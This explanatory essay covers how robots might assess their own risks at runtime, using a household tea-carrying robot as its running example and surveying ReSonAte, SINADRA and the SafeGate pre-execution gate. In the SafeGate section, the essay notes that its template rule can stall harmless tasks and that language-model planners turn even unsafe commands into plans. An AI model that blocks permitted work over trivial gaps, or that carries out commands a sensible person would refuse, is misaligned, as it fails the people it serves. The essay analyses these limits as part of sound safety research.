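# Robots that assess their own risks and learn what people find acceptable

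## What would it mean for a robot to analyse its own risks?

An embodied agent is a system that perceives a physical environment and acts in it, such as a household robot, a delivery drone or a self-driving car. It can injure people because it moves heavy, hot or sharp things near them, and safety engineers try to keep such injuries rare and slight. They do most of this work at design time, before the machine enters service. They ask what could go wrong, decide what the machine should do about it, and gather evidence that it does so. This suits a robot in a fenced-off factory cell, but in a home people move the furniture, visitors arrive, and nobody has written down what the household expects. One proposal is for the machine to do part of the analysis itself at runtime (while it is operating) and judge the outcome by what the people around it would accept.

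### A cup of tea

An elderly woman in an armchair asks her home robot for a cup of tea. Her four-year-old grandson is playing on the floor between the kitchen and the chair.

A hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm. A full, hot cup passing the boy at head height is a hazard, as are the toy car that could catch the robot's wheel and the woman's unsteady grip when she takes the cup. The cup is a hazard on every trip past the boy, even though most trips will end without harm.

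Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Suppose, with invented figures, that the boy runs into the robot on one trip in 50, and that one in ten of those collisions tips the tea over him. The tea then spills on him on one trip in 500. The severity depends on how hot the tea is, since tea straight from the kettle can scar a small child, while lukewarm tea just leaves him wet and upset.

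A mitigation is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. The robot could fit a lid, slow down, go behind the sofa, let the tea cool, ask the woman to call the boy over, or refuse and leave the job to his mother. A lid that contains nine spills out of ten lowers the figure to one trip in 5,000. The risk that remains after mitigation is called the residual risk, and the robot could eliminate it only by never carrying tea.

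A social norm is a group's shared expectation about what people should or should not do in a given situation. For example, adults are expected not to carry boiling liquid over a child's head, nudge the child aside with the tray, or serve an eighty-year-old tea in a toddler's beaker without asking. The last norm creates a difficulty because the beaker may be the best available mitigation according to the risk estimates.

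### How engineers do it before release

The conventional process begins with the operational design domain, the set of conditions engineers design the system for. For the tea robot, that might be a single storey, dry level floors and loads under two kilograms. The engineers then list hazards within those limits. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from a fault in a component, such as the gripper losing power, and traces its consequences. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident, such as tea spilling on the boy, and works back to its possible causes.

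They then rate each hazard by likelihood and severity, which determines how rigorously they must address it. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety functions, grades those functions by "safety integrity level". *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains that the standard's tables list the safety measures developers must apply at each step of the work for each level. Machinery designers also follow the three-step method, in which they first try to remove hazards by design, then guard against those they cannot remove, and finally warn people about any that remain. Here that could mean a cup holder that cannot tip, a sensor that stops the robot when something enters its path, and a warning in the manual about small children.

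The engineers use the ratings to write safety requirements precise enough to test, such as "the robot shall stop within 20 centimetres of detecting an obstacle". They test and analyse the robot against these requirements before release and present the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

This works when its assumptions hold. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) give the example of the driverless trains on London's Docklands Light Railway, where physical barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system governs the traffic. Such railways have good safety records. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) list the assumptions that a responsible human can take over, that the system behaves deterministically (so that a test today is informative about its behaviour tomorrow),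 that the operating context has known limits, and that the specification is correct and complete before operation begins.

The same authors express the overall aim in set notation, using a car's automatic emergency brake as the example. Let S be the set of situations that the engineers know to be safe, which they call the safety envelope, and let EB be the braking manoeuvre. The brake is safe if EB(S) ⊆ S, meaning that braking from any situation inside the envelope leaves the car inside it. We would want the same guarantee for every movement of the tea robot. But the guarantee doesn't cover situations outside S, which include dangers the engineers know about and can design against as well as dangers nobody has thought of.

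### Where the method runs out

People rarely state all of what they want. "Bring me my tea" doesn't mention the carpet, the child, the sleeping husband or the good china, because any human helper would take these into account without being told. McDermid and colleagues include this in their definition of autonomous systems, whose objectives designers can define only partially or implicitly. Someone driving from York to London will "fill in" the missing details along the way. When a machine does the driving, it has to fill them in instead. Designers can specify some tasks fairly precisely. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of picking out the tiles in a CAPTCHA test that contain a traffic light. Carrying tea through a family's living room is much harder to specify.

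Safety researchers call the resulting mismatch the semantic gap. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) define it as the gap between intended and specified functionality, which arises when people's implicit and ambiguous intentions are more diverse than the explicit specification. They attribute it to three causes: the complexity and unpredictability of the environment; the complexity and unpredictability of the system and its interactions with other machines, operators, users and bystanders; and the transfer of decisions from a person to a system that lacks the person's understanding of what the decision is about.

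A specification insufficiency is one such hole, in which the system does what was specified but the specified behaviour is not safe or acceptable. The tea robot might have two requirements, to hold the cup upright and to keep at least 30 centimetres away from any person. If the boy is sitting in its way, the robot stops 31 centimetres from him, with a steaming cup level with his eyes, and stays there until he moves. It has met both requirements and nothing in it has broken, so an analysis that starts from broken components will not find the problem.

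Car makers have a standard for this class of hazard, ISO 21448. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which includes hazards from gaps in the specification and from the limits of sensors and learned components, while the older ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics. ISO 21448 calls a scenario that reveals one of these gaps or limits a triggering condition. Developers are expected to find as many triggering conditions as they can, design against them or restrict where the vehicle may operate, and then argue that few enough remain undiscovered. Burton and McDermid accept this as a real extension of the older approach, but point out that the standard gives no guidance on setting a number for "few enough", and that some triggering conditions in a complex system will always remain unknown.

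Listing more situations scales badly. If the engineers describe the living room by n yes-or-no features (child present, child moving, lid on, rug in the way), there are 2<sup>n</sup> combinations, so thirty features already give more than a billion. Rueß and Burton describe how the car industry still gathers driving scenarios from fleets of real and simulated vehicles, trying to build a kind of "digital rail". They find this expensive, and unclear about when to stop. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how developers close each gap they discover by adding a service or an operating mode. But odd cases keep appearing, and each dedicated fix makes the vehicle more complicated and less flexible when it meets the next one.

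A list made for one place also doesn't carry over to another. McDermid and colleagues note that the same humanoid robot might work in a retirement home and in a factory, with different hazards and mitigations in each. Hazards change even within one living room, as they will when the boy learns to climb.

More thorough engineering might at least reduce these difficulties, but it would not settle disagreements between people. The woman wants her tea hot, now, and in her own cup, but the boy's mother wants no hot drinks in the room while he is on the floor. The engineers cannot complete the specification without taking a side. Rueß (2022) suggests in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* that a robot companion might count as beneficial if it acts on the intentions of its own human companion, but other people may have different or even contradictory intentions, and there are also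 wider social values to consider. Burton and McDermid list such conflicts, including different views of how much residual risk is tolerable, among the sources of what they call specification uncertainty.

Rueß and Burton consider several ways to stay within the old method. Designers can restrict what the learned part of the system may do, return to conventional control, or pair the learned part with a simple, well-understood controller and a monitor that switches over when a proposed action looks unsafe. They think these options suit only a rather small class of systems. The monitor is the most attractive, but somebody has to specify which actions are unsafe, and that specification can have gaps like any other. A flat ban on hot liquids would protect the boy, but it would also leave the woman without tea on days when he is not there. Once designers reject such bans, more of the safety depends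 on functions that behave differently from one situation to the next. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* finds the three-step method and the integrity levels generally insufficient for such functions.

### Three tasks to hand over

"The robot analyses its own risks" can mean any of three things, and a designer can leave some of them to the robot and keep the rest.

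1. **Finding hazards and estimating risk.** The robot notices the boy, the toy car and the hot cup, and works out how likely a scald is and how bad it would be.
2. **Choosing a mitigation.** It picks the lid, the detour, the wait, the question to the woman, or the refusal.
3. **Judging what is acceptable.** It decides that one scald in 5,000 trips is, or is not, low enough for a cup of tea, and that the toddler's beaker will or will not do.

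A robot can estimate risks without deciding which ones are acceptable. Suppose it reports only that the risk is one in 500 without a lid on the tea, one in 5,000 with a lid, and close to zero if the tea stands until it is lukewarm. Someone else then has to decide. This might be the mother, over the phone, or the manufacturer, who has built in a risk acceptance criterion, a rule for when residual risk is low enough to be tolerated. Even perfect estimates could leave the question open, since the same one-in-5,000 risk might be acceptable if the robot were bringing heart medicine but too high if it were bringing a second biscuit with the tea.

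The safety literature makes similar distinctions, though for the people who assess a machine. McDermid and colleagues use one analysis for errors in the system's picture of the world and another for decisions that would be undesirable even if that picture were perfect. They also include a separate process on social acceptability, which influences what counts as acceptably safe. Rueß and Burton report a proposal that a system is safe for operation if and only if it does what it is supposed to do under foreseeable conditions (correctness), its developers have properly captured what it is supposed to do (intent), and it causes no unacceptable harm (acceptability). The robot that put a steaming cup in front of the boy's face met the correctness condition but failed on intent and, most parents would say, on acceptability.

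The second task is hard to separate from the third. A robot told to choose whichever option has the lowest residual risk of a scald will never carry tea, because refusing is always the safest option. For any tea to be delivered, somebody has to decide how much a cold drink or a long wait counts against a small chance of a burn, and that is already a judgement about acceptability. The designer can make this judgement in advance and build in the weights; otherwise the robot makes it each time it chooses between options.

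The first task also requires some judgement, because estimating the risk of harm depends on what counts as harm. A burn counts, but it is less clear whether the boy's fright counts if a machine looms over him, or the woman's embarrassment at the beaker. A designer can supply a fixed list of harms with a severity for each, so that the robot only has to estimate the risks, but that list is one more specification.

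### For and against

The plainest argument for delegating risk analysis to the robot is that it has current facts the engineers lack, about the boy, the rug and the temperature of the tea, and often nobody else can act on them in time. Emergency braking, for example, has to happen faster than a person can react. In other cases a person has time to take over but is unable to. A robot halfway across the room with a hot cup cannot reasonably hand over to a woman who has trouble getting out of her chair. McDermid and colleagues think it unrealistic to assume that a system always stays within its intended domain. When it is outside that domain and a handover would be impracticable or unethical, they want the system itself to preserve safety.

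Another argument for robots analysing their own risks is that they may meet situations nobody listed. Burton and McDermid distinguish robustness, the ability to cope with foreseen events, from resilience, the ability to absorb unforeseen ones, and argue that open environments require resilience. Rueß and Burton go further. They expect that systems with enough autonomy will need to maintain their own safety envelopes, possibly by analysing risk during operation, because hazards and ideas of acceptable risk keep changing. A robot that tracks its own uncertainty can also act to reduce it. For example, if the shape under the blanket might be the boy or a cushion, the robot can look again before it moves.

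However, a robot may not detect what its own model leaves out. Burton and McDermid call a model's complete ignorance of some relevant aspect of the system ontological uncertainty, and they conclude that resolving it takes measures from outside. If the tea robot's camera misses the boy, its risk estimate leaves him out too, so one fault disables both the careful driving and the check on it. McDermid and colleagues added in 2024 that a machine making such decisions lacks the contextual and semantic understanding that people acquire as they grow up. Testing is needed to establish how far models trained on images and text have since closed that gap.

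Delegation also makes it less clear who should answer for an injury. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli, Lawton and colleagues (2019) describe two gaps besides the semantic one: a responsibility gap, where the normal conditions for holding a person morally responsible are absent, and a liability gap, where the normal conditions for compensating the victim are absent. If the robot found the hazard, chose the lid and judged a risk of one in 5,000 acceptable, and the boy is burned anyway, his family may struggle to name a person who made the decision.

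This last objection applies most strongly to the third task. When a robot only estimates risk, some person or company still chose the threshold and can be asked to defend it. Burton and McDermid are interested in resilience, but they would keep any system that can adapt its own goals out of safety-related work in open environments, because this raises the further question of whether the new goals are appropriate. A robot comes close to adapting its own goals if it revises its threshold for acceptable risk as it works, but not if it just recalculates the chance of a spill.

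## How can a machine calculate its risk while it operates?

Engineers who fix a machine's behaviour in advance have to plan for the worst situation it could be in, which can make the machine slow or useless in ordinary ones. *Engineering Dynamic Risk and Capability Models to Improve Cooperation Efficiency* (2022) describes this problem for mobile robots in warehouses. Either robots and workers have separate areas, or a robot stops whenever its planned path overlaps a zone around a worker. The zone has to be large enough to protect a worker who suddenly turns and steps towards the robot, so the robot also stops for one who is walking away.

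Weiss and Trapp (2019) argue in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* that strict worst-case assumptions would make it impossible to develop autonomous systems at reasonable cost. They want the machine to consider the risk in its actual surroundings. Estimating risk from the current situation while the machine operates is called dynamic risk assessment. Engineers usually still describe beforehand how an accident could happen, but leave open the quantities that vary, such as the light or the condition of a camera. The machine fills these in as it works.

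### A calculation for the tea robot

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the tea robot meets a person on one trip in ten. Its detect-and-stop function fails in 1% of these meetings in good light and in 10% in poor light, and each failure ends in a bump. The lid fails in 5% of bumps. Tea reaches somebody only if all of this happens on the same trip, so the robot multiplies:

- Good light: 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or one trip in 20,000.
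- Poor light: 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one trip in 2,000.

With a light sensor, the robot can pick the line that applies. It can also calculate how much a mitigation would reduce the risk before using it. With the lid on, switching on the lamp in a dim room lowers the risk of a spill by 0.00045 per trip, which at ten trips a day prevents one spill about every seven months. Without a lid, the risks with the lamp on and off are both twenty times higher (0.001 and 0.01), and the lamp prevents a spill every eleven days. How much one mitigation helps therefore depends on which others are in place.

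If the sensor reading is ambiguous, the robot can weight the two results by their probabilities. With a 30% chance that the room is too dim, the risk is 0.7 × 0.00005 + 0.3 × 0.0005 = 0.000185 per trip.

### ReSonAte: from a diagram to a collision rate

Safety engineers draw this kind of reasoning as a bow-tie diagram. The knot in the middle is the top event, the point at which the system loses control of the hazard. Occurrences that can lead to it, called threats, fan out to the left, and its possible consequences fan out to the right. Barriers on the connecting lines can stop the sequence. For the tea robot, the threat is a person in its path and the top event is the bump, with detect-and-stop as the barrier between them. The lid is the barrier between the bump and its consequence, a scald.

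Engineers have mostly used these diagrams as drawings at design time. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, turned them into something that a vehicle can evaluate while it moves. They attach a frequency to each threat and a probability of success to each barrier, and they let both depend on the current state, s. The state has three parts: the faults present in the system, the environmental conditions, and the outputs of monitors, which are programs that check particular components. The rate of the next event in the chain is then

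R(e₂ | s) = R(e₁ | s) × [1 − P(b₁ | s)] × … × [1 − P(bₙ | s)]

where R(e | s) is how often event e occurs in state s, for example per minute, and P(b | s) is the probability that barrier b holds in that state. The system adds up what all the threats contribute to the top event, then applies the barriers on the right in the same way.

The main test used a simulated car in CARLA, a driving simulator. It covered one hazard, an obstruction in the road, with two threats: pedestrians crossing and other vehicles in the lane. The barrier against both was the neural network that drives the car, which is supposed to slow down in time. The top event was an approach to an obstruction at an unsafe speed, and the last barrier was an automatic emergency brake that uses radar. If P₁ and P₂ are the network's chances of coping with a pedestrian and with a vehicle, and P₃ is the brake's chance of preventing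 the crash, then

R(collision | s) = [R(pedestrian | s) × (1 − P₁) + R(vehicle | s) × (1 − P₂)] × (1 − P₃).

Each of the three cameras has one monitor for blur and another for blocked pixels. A seventh monitor measures how unusual the images are compared with those in its training data. When these monitors detect a problem, P₁ and P₂ fall. The emergency brake uses radar instead of the cameras, so P₃ depends on rain, which makes the simulated radar noisier. P₃ drops to zero if the radar fails.

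Hartsell and colleagues estimated the barrier probabilities by running simulations with only one threat present and counting how often it led to the top event. They used 300 runs for vehicles in the lane. If n runs had a blurred camera and k reached the top event, they estimated the chance of failure as (k + 1)/(n + 2). This formula, Laplace's rule of succession, never gives zero: a barrier that held in all of 98 blurred runs would still get a 1% chance of failing. They estimated the effect of each reading separately and then combined the results. This needs much less data but treats the readings as independent, although mud on a lens could set off both the blur and blockage monitors.

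They then compared the estimates with what happened in 608 further runs with varying weather and camera faults. Their benchmark was a fixed rate of 0.829 collisions per minute, the true average over those runs, which nobody could have known beforehand. The log-likelihood, a score for how probable a model makes the observed outcomes, was −709.8 for the changing estimate and −740.7 for the fixed one. The paper calls the difference of 30.9 a likelihood ratio, but it is the logarithm of one. The changing estimate made the observed result of each run about 5% more probable on average, a small gain that adds up to substantial evidence over 608 runs. When the changing estimate exceeded one collision per minute, it tended to be too high, which errs on the side of caution.

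This driver crashed very often, however. At 0.829 collisions per minute, the chance of at least one crash in any given minute is 56%, using the Poisson formula that Hartsell and colleagues use (1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>, for a rate λ and a time t). They acknowledge that harmful consequences are relatively frequent in their prototypes, and that such consequences in a finished product would come from rare combinations of conditions that random sampling seldom hits. The experiment therefore gives good reason to think that the method can distinguish a high risk of collision from an even higher one, but it is much weaker evidence that the method could distinguish a risk of one scald in 2,000 trips from one in 20,000.

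Hartsell and colleagues report that each risk calculation takes only 0.3 milliseconds, but that figure excludes the monitors that supply its inputs. Adding the monitors lengthened the car's processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds on a desktop computer with four graphics cards. A car at 50 km/h travels about 30 centimetres in the shorter time and three metres in the longer one. They say typical deadlines for such systems are tens of milliseconds, so the complete system would need faster monitors.

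In a second, preliminary example, a simulated underwater vehicle was following a pipeline when one of its thrusters dropped to 60% efficiency, and the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. After the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters, the estimate fell to 0.15. In both examples, the vehicle can also take the drastic step of stopping or surfacing if the risk passes a threshold that people set beforehand.

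ReSonAte updates its estimate of how likely an event is, but not of how severe it would be. If the tea robot used it unchanged, it would assign the same severity to a lukewarm cup as to a boiling one. Hartsell and colleagues list support for changing severity among their future extensions.

### SINADRA: predicting what others will do

Much of the danger in a living room or on a road depends on what somebody is about to do. *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (Wolf, 2024) gives the example of an automated car that follows another at a safe distance on a motorway. A truck has broken down in their lane, and the car in front changes lanes at the last moment without braking. The automated car is now much too close to the truck, because it kept a safe distance only from the vehicle directly in front.

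Reich and Trapp (2020) introduced SINADRA ("situation-aware dynamic risk assessment") to imitate how people reason about risk from uncertain knowledge. Earlier techniques typically predict other people's movements from their current positions and speeds. SINADRA also looks for causes that make a change in behaviour likely before the change begins.

It represents these causes in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which circles stand for uncertain quantities and arrows show which quantities influence others. Each circle has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that influence it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the boy has a 2% chance of crossing the robot's path in the next five seconds while he plays, but a 40% chance if his toy car has just rolled across it. There is only a 50% chance that the object the camera registered was the toy car. The network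 then calculates the boy's chance of crossing as 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 21%. The robot can slow down while he is still sitting on the rug, whereas a forecast based on his speed would have predicted that he would stay there.

*Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment* (Reich, Wellstein and colleagues, 2021) presents open-source software that implements the idea in four steps. The software first classifies the situation. A Bayesian network then estimates what the other party intends to do, and the software generates a range of possible paths for each intention. Finally, it rates the risk. The paper illustrates this in the CARLA driving simulator by estimating the risk that a vehicle in front will brake.

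SINADRA comes from Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, where it is part of a larger plan. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into three functions. Risk assessment, which SINADRA does, estimates how dangerous the present situation is. Capability assessment determines what the machine can currently do about it, given problems such as worn brakes or a dirty camera. Risk control uses both results to adjust the machine's behaviour. For example, if a car has a built-in rule about its distance from other cars, risk control could change that distance to suit the conditions.

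Capability assessment matters most when machines from different makers work together. Schneider and colleagues describe a hay baler that controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. The baler's maker cannot know in advance how reliable the tractor's steering will be. Each machine therefore carries a certificate that states what it can guarantee if the other machine provides certain guarantees. Safety experts approve these certificates beforehand. The machines compare them when the farmer connects the baler to the tractor, and the result can determine, for example, how fast the two may travel together.

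The institute is cautious about relying on these risk estimates for safety. Schneider and colleagues keep a simple conventional safeguard as the last layer of defence and place the more sophisticated risk estimates outside it, so that the safeguard rarely has to act. They consider it an open question whether anyone can make AI-based risk models as dependable as ordinary safety software. With learned perception, they note, a program can estimate how likely the camera's current output is to be wrong, but this estimate is often so high that the machine would react constantly. One remedy is to combine the uncertainty from several successive moments.

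Researchers have built similar estimates for robots that work within arm's reach of people. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) describes an earlier index that combines the distance between robot and person, their relative speed, and the robot's effective inertia at the point of impact. It also describes a Bayesian model by Dittrich and Woern (2016) that adds the person's posture and attention. Posture and attention would matter for the tea robot too, since a boy with his back turned is less likely to get out of the way.

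### Trying out actions in simulation

A robot can also carry a simulator and use it to test possible actions before it moves. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, calls this mechanism a consequence engine. It generates the robot's possible next actions, simulates each one together with the people and objects nearby, and scores the results. According to *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021), the engine typically tries 30 actions and simulates each for ten seconds. A robot that decides twice a second would therefore have to simulate 300 seconds in half a second, which requires a simulator that runs 600 times faster than real time.

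Winfield, Blum and Liu, in *Towards an ethical robot*, tested the engine on a robot that could sometimes choose to put itself at risk. Other small robots played the humans, and the danger was a hole in the floor. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explains how the engine selects an action. It scores each simulated outcome separately for the robot and the human, with 0 meaning safe. The robot normally picks an action that avoids a collision, but if the simulation shows the human falling into the hole, it may collide with the human on purpose to prevent the fall. The robot never fell into the hole.

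Rescue became harder when two "humans" were heading for the hole. *On internal models part 2* (Winfield, 2014) shows a run in which the robot dithered between them and saved neither. A robot that compares its options many times a minute can switch targets whenever the scores shift slightly, even if it would have saved either one by staying with it. Winfield did not claim that the robot was ethical in any formal sense.

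*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) points out that the simulator can reveal harm from doing nothing, such as harm to someone in danger whom the robot fails to intercept. A bow-tie diagram includes such harm only if an engineer has drawn it. But somebody still has to supply the simulator's physics and the scores. If the tea robot's simulator treats tea as part of the cup, no simulated trip will end in a spill.

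*Action Planning for Autonomous Systems with respect to Safety Aspects*, by Ertle, Gamrad and colleagues, uses a world model that the robot can learn for itself. The model predicts what each action does in each situation, and the robot revises it when the result differs from the prediction. Engineers supply knowledge of hazards separately, as general "safety principles", before the robot starts work. One principle is that plastic near intense heat is dangerous. Suppose a household robot has to put a plastic bowl down beside the sink, and the nearest flat surface is a hot stove. The robot's database lists the bowl as plastic and the stove as hot, so the principle applies even though nobody wrote a rule about bowls and stoves.

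The risk of each predicted situation is its severity multiplied by its probability. Ertle and colleagues also calculate a safety margin, which measures what would happen if the robot's next n actions were random. If one of three possible actions is fatal, the risk is 33% for n = 1. One step earlier, where one of three possible actions leads to that situation, the risk is 0% for n = 1 but 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11%, for n = 2. These percentages measure how much room the robot has for its own mistakes, not the chance of an accident if it follows its plan correctly.

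To plan a route, the program gives each step one penalty point plus one for each percentage point of risk, and a standard algorithm finds the route with the lowest total. Ertle and colleagues tested this in an arcade game where a character must cross a grid containing acid. The program avoided the shortest route, which ran beside the acid, and took a nine-step route with a total of 37 points. Most of those points came from a narrow passage that it could not avoid. Adding a moving monster and an emerald to collect raised the number of possible situations from 23 to 816, which is discouraging for use in a real living room. Ertle and colleagues also assume that the system has no faults and that its picture of the relevant surroundings is complete. They leave learning new safety principles to later work.

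### Hazards with no place in the model

The tea robot's calculation leaves out the moment when the woman takes the cup. If she drops it on her lap on one trip in 1,000, the risk of a scald in poor light is 0.0015 per trip, three times the robot's figure. The lamp still reduces the risk by 0.00045, but that is now a 30% reduction instead of 90%.

Leaving out the woman's grip doesn't matter if the robot only has to compare lamp on with lamp off, because her grip adds the same risk to both. The omission is more likely to cause an error when the robot checks its risk against a fixed limit. Suppose the household accepts one scald in 5,000 trips. In good light, the robot calculates a risk of one in 20,000 and sets off, although the true risk is slightly more than one in 1,000. The comparison also goes wrong when an option changes the omitted risk, as a lid would if it made the cup harder to hold.

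Wolf describes a vehicle climbing a slope off-road. Its sensors report an obstacle, and the collision avoidance function slows it down. The vehicle loses traction and begins to slide, and it could roll over. An expert driver might accept the collision and bring the vehicle to safety further on. A risk model that includes only collisions can't be used to weigh the collision against the rollover, so braking always appears safer.

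*Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) describes how to build models that include many kinds of risk and mark the limits of what they cover. The basic unit is the risk factor, which divides the possible states of the machine and its surroundings into safe, risky and unlabelled ones. Events that lead into the risky region are called endangerments, and events that lead out are called mitigations. Several factors combine into a risk structure, which also records how they depend on each other. The work is mainly qualitative, so it produces no figure like one in 20,000, but the unlabelled region does represent what isn't known.

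Designers then have to choose what the machine does in an unlabelled state. Gleirscher takes the permissive approach, which starts by identifying dangerous states and allows the rest. The alternative starts with nothing allowed and gradually adds safe states, which he thinks can be too restrictive. For example, if the family gets a dog and nobody has analysed the risks dogs pose, a permissive robot would carry the tea past the dog, while a restrictive one would stay in the kitchen.

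### When the probabilities are wrong

Even a complete diagram can contain outdated numbers. If a year in the dishwasher has warped the lid so that it fails in 25% of bumps, the true risk in poor light is 0.0025, but the robot still calculates 0.0005. Monitors help only with changes that somebody thought to monitor. ReSonAte can rate the driving network as less reliable when the images look unfamiliar, but the size of that adjustment depends on simulations that engineers ran earlier.

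Multiplication can also cause errors, because it assumes that the barriers fail independently. ReSonAte makes this assumption within each state. It can therefore account for poor light that weakens two barriers at once, if the state includes light and the engineers measured both effects, but not for a shared cause that the state leaves out. Suppose that the tea robot uses one camera both to detect people and to check that the lid is on properly. In good light, detection still fails in 1% of meetings and the lid in 5%. But smears on the lens cause most of the detection failures, and in half of the meetings where detection fails, the lid is loose too. The true risk per trip is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0005, ten times the calculated figure, though neither barrier's average failure rate has changed.

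*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that common causes of failure can make redundant protections much less effective than they appear. It recommends modelling the dependencies explicitly in a Bayesian network and using simpler fault and event trees for early indications of risk. Explicit modelling works for dependencies the engineers suspect, but it requires estimating more probabilities.

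### Learning during operation

A machine could correct outdated numbers itself. Hartsell and colleagues mention continuous updating from operational data, but only as future work. *LADRI* (2024) relies more heavily on data than SINADRA does, training a machine-learning model to predict risk in complex driving scenarios instead of using a Bayesian network. Training a model on data before release is different from letting it revise its risk estimates in service.

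*State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) covers the wider field of software that reconfigures itself as conditions change. It finds that most methods choose between configurations by their expected benefit and some also consider cost, but few consider estimated risk. One exception is a method by Cailliau and van Lamsweerde (2017), evaluated on ambulance dispatching. Their software monitors how often obstacles occur, calculates how this affects the system's main goals, and switches to other countermeasures when a goal is met less often than required. With this method, the tea robot would count how often the lid failed and change to a different cup if it failed too often.

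Counting failures works well for barriers that fail often or harmlessly. The family could test the lid with cold water twenty times in an afternoon. Detect-and-stop is harder to measure this way. The robot makes ten trips a day and meets one person, so a 1% failure rate produces one failure in about a hundred days, and in each failure the robot bumps into somebody while carrying hot tea. A manufacturer with a thousand such robots would see ten failures a day and could update the estimate quickly, but the estimate would be an average over homes with different lamps, rugs and children.

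More data of this kind improves the numbers in the diagram but adds nothing to its structure. Even after counting bumps for years, the robot could still have no branch for the woman's grip. Someone has to propose that branch, and developers have begun trying language models for this.

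## How do robots run by language models look for hazards and choose a response?

No engineer drew a branch for the woman's unsteady grip in the tea robot's bow-tie diagram. A large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions, can suggest one. People have written a great deal about old age, hot drinks and small children, so a model trained on that text can identify the risk of an eighty-year-old spilling a full cup. A vision-language model, which also learns from images, can look for hazards in the robot's camera images.

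Developers usually divide the work into steps. A model describes the scene, for example a boy on the floor, a toy car, and a woman in an armchair. It then lists what could go wrong and rates how bad each outcome would be. The model or an ordinary program chooses a response, a planner turns the response into a sequence of actions, and a monitor checks the robot as it carries them out. Systems differ mainly in which steps the language model performs. This matters because a language model may give a different answer when somebody rewords the question, whereas a fixed rule always gives the same output for the same input.

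### SafeGate: one request, twelve cells

In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) introduced SafeGate, which examines a command before the robot plans anything. They argue that most planners built on language models will turn any command into a plan, including commands a sensible person would refuse. Earlier tools check the plan against written constraints, so they miss hazards that nobody thought to write down.

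SafeGate has six stages. In the first, a language model receives the command, a description of the scene, a profile of the user and a statement of what the robot can do, and fills in a Hazard Analysis Matrix with three levels and four categories of hazard. At the task level the model considers only the command, at the environment level it adds the scene, and at the user level it adds the user's profile. Obi and colleagues adapted the categories from two safety standards, ISO 13482 for personal care robots and ISO 12100 for machinery. Physical hazards injure people or damage things. Psychological hazards include fright and loss of privacy or dignity. Operational hazards arise when the task exceeds what the robot can do safely, and consequential hazards are dangers that remain after the robot has finished.

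The request for tea might fill the matrix as follows (the entries are invented):

| | Physical | Psychological | Operational | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Hot tea scalds | None found | A full cup is hard to keep level | A hot cup stands wherever the robot leaves it |
| **Environment** | The boy is on the route | A machine passing close by frightens him | The sofa hides part of the floor from the camera | He can reach the side table |
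| **User** | Her grip is unsteady | A toddler's beaker humiliates her | The robot can't tell when she has hold of the cup | She may try to carry the cup back herself |

The analysis now covers the user's grip and the side table, where the danger begins only after the robot has left. The instructions also require the model to flag what it doesn't know about the user, such as how firmly she can hold a cup, instead of assuming the best. The model puts these unknowns on a separate list and marks whether each one is critical to the decision.

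The second stage matches each hazard to a template from a library that people have written. A template for hot liquids, for example, would contain conditions that prevent a scald, with blanks for the drink and the person at risk. The third stage is an ordinary program that goes through six rules and applies the first that fits:

1. If a severe hazard cannot be prevented, reject the command.
2. If it is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented, ask.
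3. If a hazard has no template, wait until somebody writes one.
4. If a critical fact is missing, ask.
5. If the model is unsure about a hazard that it has given the highest severity, ask.
6. Otherwise, go ahead.

If every hazard in the tea matrix has a template, the fourth rule applies, and the robot asks the woman whether she can hold a full cup. It adds her answer to the profile and runs the analysis again. But the third rule applies to any hazard, however slight. If the library has no template for the humiliation the beaker might cause, the robot can't serve the tea until the user creates one. The user then has to write part of the specification, and although they know the household well, they have probably never written a safety condition.

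SafeGate finds and sorts hazards but doesn't estimate risk, because none of the six rules takes into account how likely the harm is. The model records a hazard's severity, whether the robot can prevent it, and the model's confidence in the identification. The gate would give the same result whether a spill happened once in 2,000 trips or once in 20,000.

### The safety contract

Once the gate approves a command, the fourth stage combines the conditions from the matching templates into a task safety contract. It has three kinds of condition, illustrated here with invented examples. An invariant must hold throughout the task, such as the cup staying level with its lid on. A guard must hold before a particular action, so the robot lets go only when the woman's hand is around the cup. An abort condition stops the robot, for instance when the boy comes within half a metre of the tea.

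The planner receives the contract in ordinary language and writes a plan. In the fifth stage, a program steps through the plan without moving the robot. At every step, it tracks where the robot would be, what the robot would be holding, which objects are hot or sealed, and how far away each person is, and checks the plan against the contract. If the plan still fails after a set number of repairs, SafeGate rejects the command. In the sixth stage, a monitor applies the same contract while the robot works. Any violation halts the robot, and the monitor then blocks all further actions so the planner can't override the halt.

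This monitor checks conditions before and after each action, so if "carry the cup to the armchair" is a single action, the boy could run up to the robot and away again between checks. A permanent halt can also leave the robot standing in front of the boy with a steaming cup, the problem described earlier.
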